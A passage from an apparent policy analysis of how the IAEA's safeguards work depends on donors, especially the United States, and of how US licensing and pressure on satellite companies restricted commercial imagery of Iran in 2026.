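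- access to archives from satellites that stopped working before 2000
- software and algorithms for processing images and spotting changes
- credits to pay for processing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and for ArcGIS Online, an American mapping service
- at least 300 terabytes of storage, and three servers
- training in radar, thermal and other specialised kinds of imagery
- consultants, cost-free experts and junior professional officers

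Old archives of satellite images can show when a site first appeared, even if the images are not very sharp. SPOT-1, a French satellite launched in 1986, could show details about ten metres across, which Lafitte and colleagues consider enough to detect the construction of a large nuclear complex.

Much of the list consists of things any organisation can buy. The IAEA asked for help to send three or four people to the user conference of Esri, which makes ArcGIS, and for an expert or junior officer to manage Jira, an ordinary program for tracking work. It asked governments for these because its regular budget did not cover them, and a modest increase in dues would remove the need.

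Other help the agency requested is harder to replace. It wanted its analysts to visit mines, enrichment plants, reactors, heavy water plants and waste stores so that they could recognise such places from above. As with inspectors' training, only states with such facilities can offer this. It also wanted "spectral libraries". Each material reflects light in its own pattern across many wavelengths, and a library records these patterns for materials from the nuclear fuel cycle so that analysts can match them against satellite measurements. Compiling one requires the materials and a laboratory to measure them in. Most countries with both have nuclear weapons or a nuclear industry that the IAEA inspects.

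The cloud credits could create a new kind of reliance. When a donor pays for processing on one company's servers, the agency's staff will tend to build their tools to run there. If the donor then stops paying, the agency has to find the money itself or move everything elsewhere. Confidentiality is also a concern, because even a collection of ordinary commercial images reveals where the agency has been looking. The department has been more careful with some other tools. In 2024–2025 it introduced a chatbot whose language model runs offline on the department's own premises to protect its data.

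The agency also sought help with machine learning, including any image sets it could use to train a program. It wanted software that could choose the most relevant pictures, detect new buildings and compare images of a site with the plans that the state declared under the Additional Protocol. Whoever supplies the training images has some influence on what such a program recognises. If most of the images show European and American plants, the program may be worse at spotting a plant of a different design. The 2022 plan partly addresses this because it includes a request for tools that keep a human analyst involved and help the analyst understand and trust the results.

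These requests date from 2022, but the need remains. In its January 2026 priorities, the IAEA made remote sensing a separate departmental objective. It had previously been one item under a broader heading.

### The people who interpret the images

Britain continued to help with analysts after the unit was running. *UK Safeguards Support for the IAEA*, the UK Safeguards Support Programme's annual report for 2010–2011, lists one task for training in satellite imagery analysis and another for an imagery expert. Two years later the programme was still training the agency's analysts and paying for a five-year expert post in the unit.

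Another British-funded analyst started work in Vienna in January 2020 on a two-year appointment, which Britain then extended by three years, to January 2025. UKNNL (2026) still lists satellite imagery analysts among the specialists it places at the IAEA.

Canada has done the same. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *FY23/24 IAEA Satellite Imagery Cost-Free Expert* records a grant to the IAEA of 506,803.50 Canadian dollars, or €346,000, for an imagery expert from January 2024 to December 2025. That is about €173,000 a year, enough to buy more than 400 images at BlackSky's 2018 price. As in the British arrangement, the donor's money goes to the agency.

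These posts seem to be a regular part of the unit's staffing rather than temporary help. When the agency asked Britain for the analyst who arrived in 2020, it said the section needed to "maintain and grow its current analytical capabilities". In the 2022–2023 plan, it asked for an expert in data science and artificial intelligence to sustain its existing capabilities. The American rules described earlier make the IAEA responsible for staffing its own long-term work, and interpreting satellite images seems clearly to be long-term work. Because each appointment is temporary, the unit can also expect to lose people who know the work and have to start again with someone new.

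Donor-funded analysts can affect the IAEA's imagery work even when the agency pays for every image itself. UKNNL notes that the expert who started in 2020 contributed to both the collection and the analysis of images. Someone in that job may help decide which sites to photograph and when. Imagery analysts also sit in the state evaluation groups for countries with complex nuclear industries, although the IAEA does not specify whether donor-funded analysts are among them. Donor funding does not prove bias, because colleagues can check these analysts' findings. But the table above shows the IAEA alone choosing what to photograph, so it may understate donors' role.

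Donors also train the agency's permanent staff. The American, British and Australian support programmes contribute to courses in the analytical skills needed to evaluate states, such as weighing evidence against several explanations. Britain separately provided training in reading images. In 2022 the IAEA was drawing up a single curriculum for state evaluation and planned to align the donors' courses with it. It said it needed a total of 95 active support tasks for staff training to continue.

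### Software, and the case of MOSAIC

Computing is now the safeguards department's largest expense after staff, ahead of inspection equipment. Donors were helping with computing before the imagery unit's present tools existed. Britain's task list for 2010–2011, for example, includes a consultant for re-engineering the agency's main safeguards information system.

The largest overhaul came later, in a project called MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology), which ran from 2015 to 2018 and updated the system in which inspectors and analysts keep and compare their information. It cost about €41 million, which came from both the regular budget, funded by members' dues, and voluntary contributions. Upkeep has also needed donors. In 2021 Britain gave money to a task called "Keeping Safeguards IT Updated", which pays for new programs and improvements to existing ones.

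In July 2018 Bloomberg reported that MOSAIC's analytical tools relied on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose early customers included US intelligence agencies. The software helped inspectors see connections between people, places and materials. Customers can run this kind of program on their own closed networks, so Palantir's involvement does not show that the company or the US government could read the agency's files. But it did make the agency depend on an American firm to update and repair a tool that its staff used in forming their judgements, whoever paid for the licence.

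Some software comes directly from government laboratories. The European Commission's research centre worked with the IAEA on The Big Table, a program for analysing trade in nuclear-related goods, which the agency planned to install on the safeguards network. The centre was also helping the agency assess KNIME, a data-analysis platform. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory offered ORION, which models how material moves through a country's nuclear industry, and was discussing a trial with the agency. Such models contain assumptions about how reactors and fuel plants perform, which the agency would need to be able to inspect and change before relying on the results.

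### Donors who collect published information

Satellite images are part of the published material the department uses. The IAEA also has its own system that automatically monitors news and other sources, and a section of the department sends staff a digest of open-source information every working day. Donors help mainly where the agency lacks language skills, subscriptions or specialist knowledge.

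Britain funds two Regional Information Collection Centres, which cover East Asia and the Middle East, the regions of North Korea and Iran. The IAEA lists these centres and a South Korean task, "Provision of Open Source Information", as help with sources that are not in English. South Africa helps gather information from new media. The European Commission, Britain and Hungary each have a task on trade data, which analysts search for purchases that might point to a secret nuclear programme. Australia and the United States have provided consultants to help collect and analyse information.

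As at the British centres, whoever runs such a task chooses what to pass on, whereas the IAEA usually decides which building to photograph. South Korea knows more than most countries about North Korea and can read its publications in the original, but the two are still technically at war. The agency can look up any article it receives and judge it. It finds it much harder to notice what a donor has left out, so its own monitoring system is an important check on what donors send.

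## How far the IAEA depends on its largest donor

The United States helps with most parts of IAEA safeguards, but an organisation can receive a lot of outside help without depending on it. The difference matters because a threat to withdraw support works only if losing it would harm the organisation.

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that organisations yield to whoever controls the resources they need. The supplier's influence is strongest when the resource is important, the supplier is free to withhold it and there are few other sources. A resource's importance depends on both its share of the organisation's total supplies and whether the organisation could keep working without it. A factory may spend very little on electricity, for example, but still stop when the power fails.

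The IAEA's dependence on a supplier can be judged by how much the supplier provides, how much its loss would hurt and how soon another could replace it. A large share alone shows only heavy use. An office that buys all its paper from one shop does not depend on that shop if there is another across the street. Dependence here requires both that the loss would do serious harm and that no replacement could be found quickly.

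A government is freer to withhold voluntary support than dues, though it can also pay its dues late.

### What the United States provides

The most complete figures are for 2022, and come from GAO. That year safeguards received $160.6 million from the regular budget and $27.4 million in cash from donors. The American share depends heavily on what one counts:

| 2022 | United States | All members | US share |
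|---|---|---|---|
| Dues, whole agency ($ million) | 105.0 | 417.9 | 25% |
| Voluntary cash, whole agency ($ million) | 89.8 | 118.5 | 76% |
| Voluntary cash, safeguards only ($ million) | 17.6 | 27.4 | 64% |
| Support tasks for safeguards | 105 | 410 | 26% |

The United States also gave safeguards $13.1 million in kind, bringing its voluntary help to $30.7 million. That figure cannot be converted into a share of the total because the IAEA does not track the value of gifts in kind, and only some governments supply estimates.

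The 64 per cent American share of cash gifts amounted to only about 9 per cent of the $188 million that safeguards received from dues and donors together. If the United States paid for a quarter of the safeguards budget, as it did for the agency's budget as a whole, its dues came to roughly $40 million, more than twice its cash gifts. Its dues and gifts together would then make up about 31 per cent of the $188 million.

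Safeguards also relies less on American donations than the rest of the agency does. Four fifths of the voluntary cash that the United States gave in 2022 went to other programmes, where it made up 79 per cent of all donations.

The United States also pays for work that helps safeguards indirectly, without giving the money to the IAEA. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, allotted $103.4 million to this work in fiscal 2022. About $36 million of it paid for research, which is more than all donors together gave the safeguards department in cash. Its results include a system that sends pictures from IAEA cameras through reinforced concrete walls, and shielding that protects the cameras' memory cards from radiation. The total fell to $89.8 million the next year. The agency loses no income when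 this budget shrinks, but it has fewer new tools to choose from later.

### How concentrated the support is

Economists have a standard way to measure whether a market depends on a few sellers, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and it works for donors too. Take each donor's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring each donor's share gives large donors extra weight. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally sized donors that would produce the same concentration. If one donor gave everything, H would be 1, equivalent to one donor. If ten donors each gave a tenth, H would be 0.10, equivalent to ten donors.

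Measured by tasks, support is fairly well spread apart from the large American share. In 2022 there were 22 support programmes with 410 tasks, of which the United States had 105 (about 26%), the European Commission 35 and France 29. Squaring each programme's share of tasks and adding the results gives 0.102, the same concentration as about ten equal donors. Without the United States, the remaining 21 programmes would be about as concentrated as 15 equal donors.

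The result for cash is very different. GAO does not list safeguards cash by donor, but the American share of 64 per cent is enough to place the figure between about 1.9 and 2.4 equal donors. The upper limit assumes that the other 36 per cent came in very small amounts from many governments, which would make H about 0.41 (0.64 squared). The lower limit assumes that it all came from one other government.

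The cash calculation is weakened by its use of two sources. The $27.4 million comes from the IAEA's annual report, while the $17.6 million comes from the State Department, mainly from a letter pledging its contribution for the year. Pledged money can arrive late or in instalments. If only three quarters of the American money had reached the agency's books in 2022, the US share would drop to 48 per cent and the ceiling would rise to about 4.3 equal donors. Cash funding would still be much more concentrated than the tasks.

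Task counts treat a training visit and a new measuring instrument as equal. The American programme had just under four times as many tasks as the British one, but the United States gave well over ten times as much in a single year as Britain did in an average one. Britain spent a little over £5 million on its whole programme in the three years to March 2024. The number of tasks therefore understates the American role. The 22 counts also add up to exactly 410, the number of unique requests GAO reports. Either governments shared hardly any tasks that year or each shared task appears under only one of them, in which case some donors did more than their counts suggest.

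The cash figure probably overstates the American role. Several donors, such as Australia with its two laboratories, give much of their help in kind, which the $27.4 million leaves out. The American share of all voluntary help is probably between a quarter and two thirds, and most likely in the upper half of that range.

### Who could take over

Other governments gave safeguards about $9.8 million in cash between them in 2022. To replace the American money, they would have had to give $27.4 million, nearly three times as much. Judging by the number of tasks, the American work looks easier to take over, since the other 21 programmes would each have had to do about a third more. Four European programmes (those of the Commission, France, Britain and Germany) already had 116 tasks between them, more than the United States. These donors have enrichment plants and nuclear laboratories, so they could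 offer much of the same expertise, if not the money.

Russia and China together had 15 tasks, under 4 per cent of the total. China could clearly do more. Carlson and Tilemann describe it as a significant source of voluntary funding for the agency as a whole, but it had the fewest safeguards tasks of any donor.

New programmes grow slowly. Switzerland's had six tasks in 2022, its first full year. The agency has also looked beyond governments, signing agreements from 2021 with seven other organisations, including the Stimson Center (an American think tank), VERTIC (a British charity that specialises in verification) and the training academy of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. GAO did not establish whether any of them gave money.

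The remaining option is to raise the regular budget. All American voluntary help to safeguards in 2022 came to about 7 per cent of the agency's dues, so a 7 per cent rise would replace it, at least in money. Members approved a larger rise in 2003, a real increase of 10 per cent spread over several years. But they have just turned down a 3.8 per cent rise that would only have kept up with inflation, so they seem unlikely to approve nearly twice that to replace a donor that had withdrawn its support.

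The United States is hard to replace mainly for political reasons. Its financial contributions are small enough for other members to replace, but so far they have not wanted to. Technical limits matter more for particular services, especially those that need a nuclear site or a laboratory that can handle plutonium.

### A longer list of unpaid work

The unfunded part of the safeguards programme averaged about €23 million a year in 2018–2019 (€45.7 million in total) and €35 million a year in 2022–2023 (€69.1 million in total), according to its budgets for those years. For 2026 it is €51.3 million, but that figure includes capital projects, which may explain part of the latest increase.

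These sums are plans, so they do not show that dependence has doubled. Donors' cash gifts stayed at about 15 per cent of safeguards income in both 2022 and 2023. If they remain near the 2023 level of €28 million, they will cover a little over half of the 2026 list, and much of the planned work will not happen unless help in kind fills the gap. IAEA officials nevertheless told GAO that they expect the safeguards programme to keep relying on donors.

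As the list grows, donors have more choice over what they fund. A donor that covers a fifth of a long list funds the items it prefers, and the items that no donor chooses wait until the next budget.

### Late dues

Since 2023 the agency has had more trouble with money that members are obliged to pay. It ran short of cash that year, recovered in 2024 after members paid, and was short again by the end of 2025. In November 2025 the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) attributed a "serious liquidity situation" to late payments and noted that all EU members had paid in full. The shortage continued in June 2026, when the European Union told the Board that the agency was already looking for savings, including in staff benefits, to cope with its frozen budget.

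Carlson and Tilemann note that the United States and China, the two largest late payers, together account for 45 per cent of the regular budget. The American share is about a quarter, so China's must be about a fifth. The agency therefore relies on China for dues almost as much as on the United States, although China donates little to safeguards.

By the three tests, dependence on dues is more worrying than dependence on gifts. American dues make up a quarter of the budget that pays for inspectors. Without them, the agency could not carry out the programme its members approved, and no other member could simply make up the loss, because a fixed scale sets what each one owes. According to GAO, the agency refuses to let donors pay inspectors because voluntary money is not guaranteed, so core work cannot depend on it. That reasoning assumes that dues are guaranteed.

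Assessed contributions are guaranteed only in the long run. A government that falls behind keeps its vote for two years, so it can pay many months late without penalty. Late payment forces the agency to postpone or drop planned work.

### What Washington has decided since 2025

The Trump administration asked Congress to cut funding for the State Department and foreign operations by 41.2 per cent from the previous year's level in fiscal 2026, which ran to the end of September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The administration also wanted to cancel $22.3 billion that Congress had already approved.

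Congress mostly rejected the administration's proposed cut. The explanatory statement for its spending agreement, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, sets aside $95 million for the IAEA in an account for non-proliferation and related aid. According to *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*, by USGLC, a coalition that campaigns for spending on diplomacy and aid, funding for the broader heading that includes this account is 45 per cent above the administration's request and 1 per cent above the previous year.

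The $95 million is separate from the American dues. It is about a tenth less than the $106.4 million in voluntary help, in cash and in kind, that the United States gave the whole agency in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the 2022 total included a special fund for Ukraine. If safeguards received the same share as in 2022, they would get about $27 million of the $95 million.

On paper, American support fell modestly over the year, but Congress only makes money available, and the administration has to pay it out. *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the administration paid the UN nothing in 2025, made one payment of $160 million in February 2026, and told Congress in August that it planned to pay $850 million. The administration has also taken the United States out of the World Health Organization and UNESCO. UN dues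 are separate from IAEA dues, and the United States remains a member of the agency, so this is only indirect evidence of how the administration will treat the IAEA.

There are signs that the same approach has reached weapons inspectors. In October 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026), a brief on reported limits on funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies, presumably including the IAEA. The State Department had identified both agencies as directly advancing American national security.

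The United States also depends on the IAEA, which it could not easily replace. American inspectors would not get into most of the places that international inspectors visit, and other governments would trust their reports less. This gives Washington a reason to keep paying, and makes a permanent withdrawal less likely than a period of late or partial payment. But the agency plans its work a year or two ahead, and it finds late or partial payment the hardest to plan for.

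### What would stop first

Suppose Washington ended its voluntary support but went on paying its dues. Inspections would continue, because dues pay for them. The effects would start in the work that American programmes pay for directly, which in 2022 looked like this:

| US programme | Cash ($ million) | In kind ($ million) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program of Technical Assistance (POTAS) | 13.5 | 4.6 | Experts, equipment and development that the IAEA requests |
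| High Priority Safeguards Projects | 1.35 | 4.0 | Urgent and often unforeseen needs |
| Environmental Sample Analysis | 0 | 4.5 | Analysis of inspectors' samples in US laboratories |
| Ukraine Assistance Fund | 2.0 | 0 | Safeguards in Ukraine |
| Excess Fissile Material | 0.75 | 0 | The agency's expenses for safeguards at US Department of Energy sites |

Emergency money would probably be lost first. The agency uses it for problems that nobody foresaw, so no other budget line covers them. The Ukraine fund began this way in 2022. The last item in the table pays for checks on the United States' own sites, which fits poorly with the rule that only dues pay for inspections. Losing it would matter little, because the NPT does not require safeguards in the United States.

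If American support ended, the evidence would first be affected through sample analysis. Inspectors would still collect dust from nuclear plants, but American laboratories now analyse part of it at no charge to the agency, and at least seven American facilities belong to the IAEA's network of laboratories. Analysis would probably be delayed rather than halted, because the agency has its own environmental laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and other countries' laboratories could take some of the work. But if a trace of enriched uranium turns up months late, the state has had months to clean up or prepare an explanation.

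The agency would lose staff next. Donors' cash paid for 59 experts and junior officers in the safeguards department in 2022. If each donor's share of those posts matched its share of the cash, the United States paid for more than half of them. The real number may be lower, since Britain and Canada also gave cash for staff. US-funded staff already in Vienna could probably finish their appointments if the agency had received the money in advance, but most would be gone within about two years. The agency would then lose some work it has come to treat as permanent.

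A cut in American funding would affect new equipment last, but for the longest time. The cylinder monitor described earlier took nearly nine years to go from formal request to prototype, so a cut in 2027 might leave inspectors without equipment they need in the mid-2030s, when there may be many more reactors to inspect. The laboratories could continue their own research, which has a separate American budget, but the agency would have no American programme to ask for working equipment based on it. Separately, Washington could restrict American companies' sales of satellite images to the agency, whoever was paying.

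Losing the American dues as well would affect the agency much sooner. If the United States withheld its quarter of the dues, every other member paid in full in January and the agency spent evenly through the year, it would run out of cash around the end of September. Staff costs make up most of the budget and are slow to cut, so the first savings would have to come from travel, which inspections require, and from contracts and equipment.

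The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the ban on those weapons, is already close to this point. In November 2026 its new head told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters). Unpaid American contributions were the main reason. The organisation may have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

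## What happens when satellite images are withheld

The IAEA could probably afford its satellite images without donors, but money would not help if a government stopped companies from selling them. The United States is best placed to do that, because American companies take many of the sharpest images. In 2026 the US government asked them to withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region. The IAEA had already lost access to Iran's most sensitive nuclear sites and was using commercial images to monitor them.

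### Licences and orders

Since 1992, every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Department of Commerce, according to *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Federal regulations (eCFR) cover satellite systems operated in the United States or by a US person. A licence binds the company whoever the customer is, so an international agency gets no automatic exemption.

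Under some licences, the government can issue a "limited-operations directive", commonly called shutter control. The Secretary of Commerce issues the directive when the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decides it is necessary. The company must then temporarily limit what its satellites photograph, what it distributes, or both, according to CounselStack's *Additional standard and temporary license conditions for Tier 3 systems*. While a directive is in force, officials can demand immediate access to any part of the system to check that the company is obeying, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints regulations.

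A 2020 revision narrowed shutter control by sorting satellites into three tiers. National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing* explains that shutter control does not apply to Tier 1, which covers satellites whose images are much the same as those from foreign sources outside American control. Restricting these images would achieve little, since customers could buy similar ones abroad. Shutter control can therefore apply only to images without a close foreign equivalent, which are also the ones the IAEA would find hardest to replace.

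The 2020 revision also committed the government to limiting restrictions to the "smallest area" and the "shortest period necessary". As of May 2026, the government had never formally used shutter control.

### A limit for one country

The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, part of the US defence authorisation act for 1997, sets a special rule for images of Israel. The US government may license them only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those already on sale. The Department of Commerce (2020) sets that limit based on what foreign companies offer.

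Until 2020 the limit was two metres, so each pixel covered a square of ground two metres on a side. In July of that year the department found that foreign companies regularly sold images at 0.4 metres, and it changed the limit to match, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. The new limit allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area, and a lorry eight metres long now spans 20 pixels instead of four.

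Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported that NOAA's limit on the resolution of satellite images of Israel was still in place in October 2023, two months after the agency had lifted its other restrictions on resolution.

The rule probably does safeguards little harm today. Images at 0.4 metres are sharp enough for most of what the agency's analysts do, and foreign companies can sell sharper ones. The IAEA also has little to inspect in Israel, which is outside the NPT. Under the old limit, though, an analyst could have bought a much sharper American picture of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz than of the reactor at Dimona, which Israel keeps outside safeguards. American law can therefore give the IAEA a better view of one country than another, even if the agency treats both alike.

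### Control without an order

The US government has found easier ways to restrict images than shutter control. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available capacity on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. Other customers could not order new pictures, and nobody had to invoke a licence. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, identifies the satellite as Ikonos and says that buying its output then meant buying practically the whole market. That would not work now because there are so many competitors.

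The US government can also ask satellite companies to withhold images without ordering them to. Its requests carry a lot of weight because it is the companies' largest customer, according to the analyst Ollie Ballinger, whose opinion article in *The New York Times* is summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50 per cent in 2025. A request may also be less constrained than an order, because the commitment to restrict the smallest area for the shortest period is part of the licensing rules, which don't cover voluntary agreements.

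Governments can set terms on images they have bought and share with others. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought from companies. In principle, Ukraine could still buy images itself. A donor that shares its image subscription with the IAEA can cut off access in the same way, but a donor that gives the agency money for images cannot do so once the money has arrived.

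The country being photographed may also be able to restrict satellite images. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory that Russia could exploit. Ukraine had an obvious wartime reason, but it is also under IAEA safeguards, and a government with something to hide could seek a similar agreement. This is a smaller risk than pressure from Washington, because few governments have as much influence with American companies as Ukraine had then.

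### The Middle East in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks on Iran led to the longest and widest restrictions on commercial images so far. Planet tightened its limits in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images by 96 hours | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
| 9 March | Extended the delay to 14 days | The same area, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
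| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 9 March | Iran and the surrounding conflict region |
| Early July | Restored access | Almost 800 places in Iran |

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the original delay excluded Iran. The date of the 14-day delay comes from *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) by CBS News, which obtained Planet's note to customers. Planet announced the indefinite restriction in an email. In *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that, according to Planet, the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images indefinitely. Planet told its customers that the government had asked providers to act "voluntarily".

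Planet would not disclose the exact area its image restriction covered. The BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* reported that, based on Planet's customer portal, it seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Israel and Gaza.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The company was already applying its own limits on who could order new images, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating or that adversaries were attacking. It has never released images of American or allied bases. After the war started, it published some high-resolution images of the region, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but within days it stopped releasing images of the Gulf. Public access to images therefore depended partly on which side owned the site.

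Planet and the US government were worried that Iran would use the pictures to choose targets. Iran reportedly received images from China and targeting data from Russia, but CJR found no evidence that Iran had used an American company's images. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would have dealt with the targeting problem. He guessed that the indefinite restriction had more to do with embarrassing things the images had revealed, such as the deaths of schoolgirls in an air strike. The Pentagon declined to comment.

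Whatever its reason, the United States asked for the restriction while it was fighting the war. Images of Iran's nuclear sites could show the effects of American bombing and what Iran was doing there, and the US government had an interest in both.

It is unclear whether any of these limits applied to the IAEA. Planet promised to release images case by case for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest", and monitoring highly enriched uranium should qualify. But if the limits did apply, Planet would still have decided which of its images the IAEA could see.

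Planet's satellites continued to photograph the region while the company kept the images in its archive, where customers could not see them, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). When the restrictions eased, customers could see nearly four months of past images. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a BBC report, lists nuclear facilities among the damaged sites visible in the restored images. SatNews described the episode as over, but Planet had only partly restored access to images of the Middle East when Ballinger's article appeared in November.

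### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because for years it had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the agency cancelled the visit.

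According to the IAEA Director General's report of 27 February 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped all its checks in Iran when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

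Inspections resumed at the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the other sites. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to 12 of the 13 that the attacks had not damaged. The other was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not returned to any of the eight damaged facilities. They had never seen the new plant at Isfahan, and the agency did not know precisely where it was.

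Iran argued that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it was under threat of further attack. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. He attended talks between the United States and Iran on 26 February, two days before the war resumed.

The new fighting stopped all the agency's remaining work on the ground. Grossi told the Board on 8 June that inspectors had just returned for one routine inspection at Bushehr (IAEA 2026). The agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge about the material at the damaged sites. When the record from seals, cameras and repeated checks is broken, inspectors have to establish again how much material there is and where it is.

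Two days later the Board adopted the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution repeated that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

### What the images could not settle

The IAEA's main concern was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Most nuclear power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium at 60 per cent. The agency considers about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, enough that it cannot rule out a bomb. If all of the stock were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten times that threshold.

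The figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day of the first attacks, although inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the material. Iran stored at least some of it in the tunnel complex at Isfahan. In a letter to Iran on 6 February 2026, the agency asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible because of vehicle traffic it had seen there in satellite images. Iran refused the same day, so the agency could not send inspectors, even though the images had helped it decide where to look.

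Analysts also saw activity at the damaged enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm its purpose. People working at a bombed plant may be clearing rubble or making the site safe, but they may also be recovering equipment or starting to rebuild.

The agency told the Board that it could provide no information on the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. It did not know whether Iran had stopped enriching. It also could not give the number of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but that problem was older, because since February 2021 Iran had kept inspectors out of the workshops that make them.

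Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is hard to track by satellite partly because it is so small. Iran kept it as a compound, uranium hexafluoride. The whole stock would weigh about 650 kilograms in that form, so a few lorries could carry it even in heavy containers. A satellite that photographs a tunnel entrance once a day misses what happens between photographs, and the images don't show what a lorry is carrying.

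An unlimited supply of commercial images would probably not have located the uranium. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors limited what the IAEA knew far more than any restriction on images did. The agency's observations at Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow in the February report also predate the restrictions.

The restrictions came when the agency most needed images. From 28 February until early June, it had no inspectors at work anywhere in Iran. The agency aims to detect within one month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. If Planet's limits applied to the IAEA, the 14-day delay alone would have used up half of that month, and the hold on images from 9 March lasted nearly four months. An April image of lorries leaving a tunnel is of limited use in July, because the lorries could be anywhere by then.

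### Whose images these were

The IAEA described its pictures of Iran as "commercially-available" and did not name the suppliers, which may well have been American. Vantor announced in early March that it had photographed rebuilding at several Iranian nuclear and missile sites, and the IAEA had previously used images from both Planet and Vantor, which was then called Maxar.

When the IAEA relies on commercial satellite images, outsiders can check what it reports. Iran has long disputed intelligence about its nuclear work that foreign governments gave the agency, but it could buy a commercial image of Isfahan and compare it with the agency's description of the site. This works only while companies are willing to sell the images. If they restrict access but exempt the IAEA, the agency can still see the site, but outsiders can no longer check its reports.

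When American companies stopped selling images, journalists had to find substitutes, and their experience is the best guide to what the IAEA could have done. Some bought high-resolution images from Airbus for low hundreds of dollars each. At $300 an image, photographing each of Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow daily for the nearly four months of the hold would have taken around 350 images and cost about $105,000. That is a fifth of the number of images the IAEA acquired from all sources in 2023. The agency could have afforded them, even at the higher price of new orders.

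Supply was a bigger problem than price. Airbus told CJR only that it complied with sanctions and export controls, and would not discuss its policy on images of the region. Planet photographs the Earth more often than any other company, and analysts need frequent images to describe traffic as regular. Airbus could probably have replaced American pictures of a damaged building, but a daily record of a tunnel entrance would have been harder to replace.

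Free European satellite images also helped *The Washington Post* check pictures released by Iran. The newspaper wanted to assess damage to American bases in the Gulf, and the most recent detailed images it could find came from Iranian state-affiliated media. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how reporters worked out the locations shown in 128 Iranian images and checked 109 of them against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which are coarse but can show whether a large building is still standing. The reporters concluded that the Iranian images were genuine. In older Planet images, they also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in the images Iran had released.

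The IAEA could use the same method to check images from a government with a stake in the outcome, but it too would need another detailed source to find out what was missing.

China was the other obvious source. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places when American companies stopped. The restrictions may therefore have done little to stop Iran's armed forces from getting images. The IAEA would have had more trouble using Chinese images. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran, so buying from them could be awkward for an agency that gets a quarter of its dues from Washington. American officials would probably also have questioned any finding based on Chinese images, just as Iran might question one based on American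 images.

The US government may gain more influence over satellite images. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. The administration has also cut funding for the next satellite in NASA's Landsat series, which provides free images, and asked NASA to study whether private companies could take over the mission.

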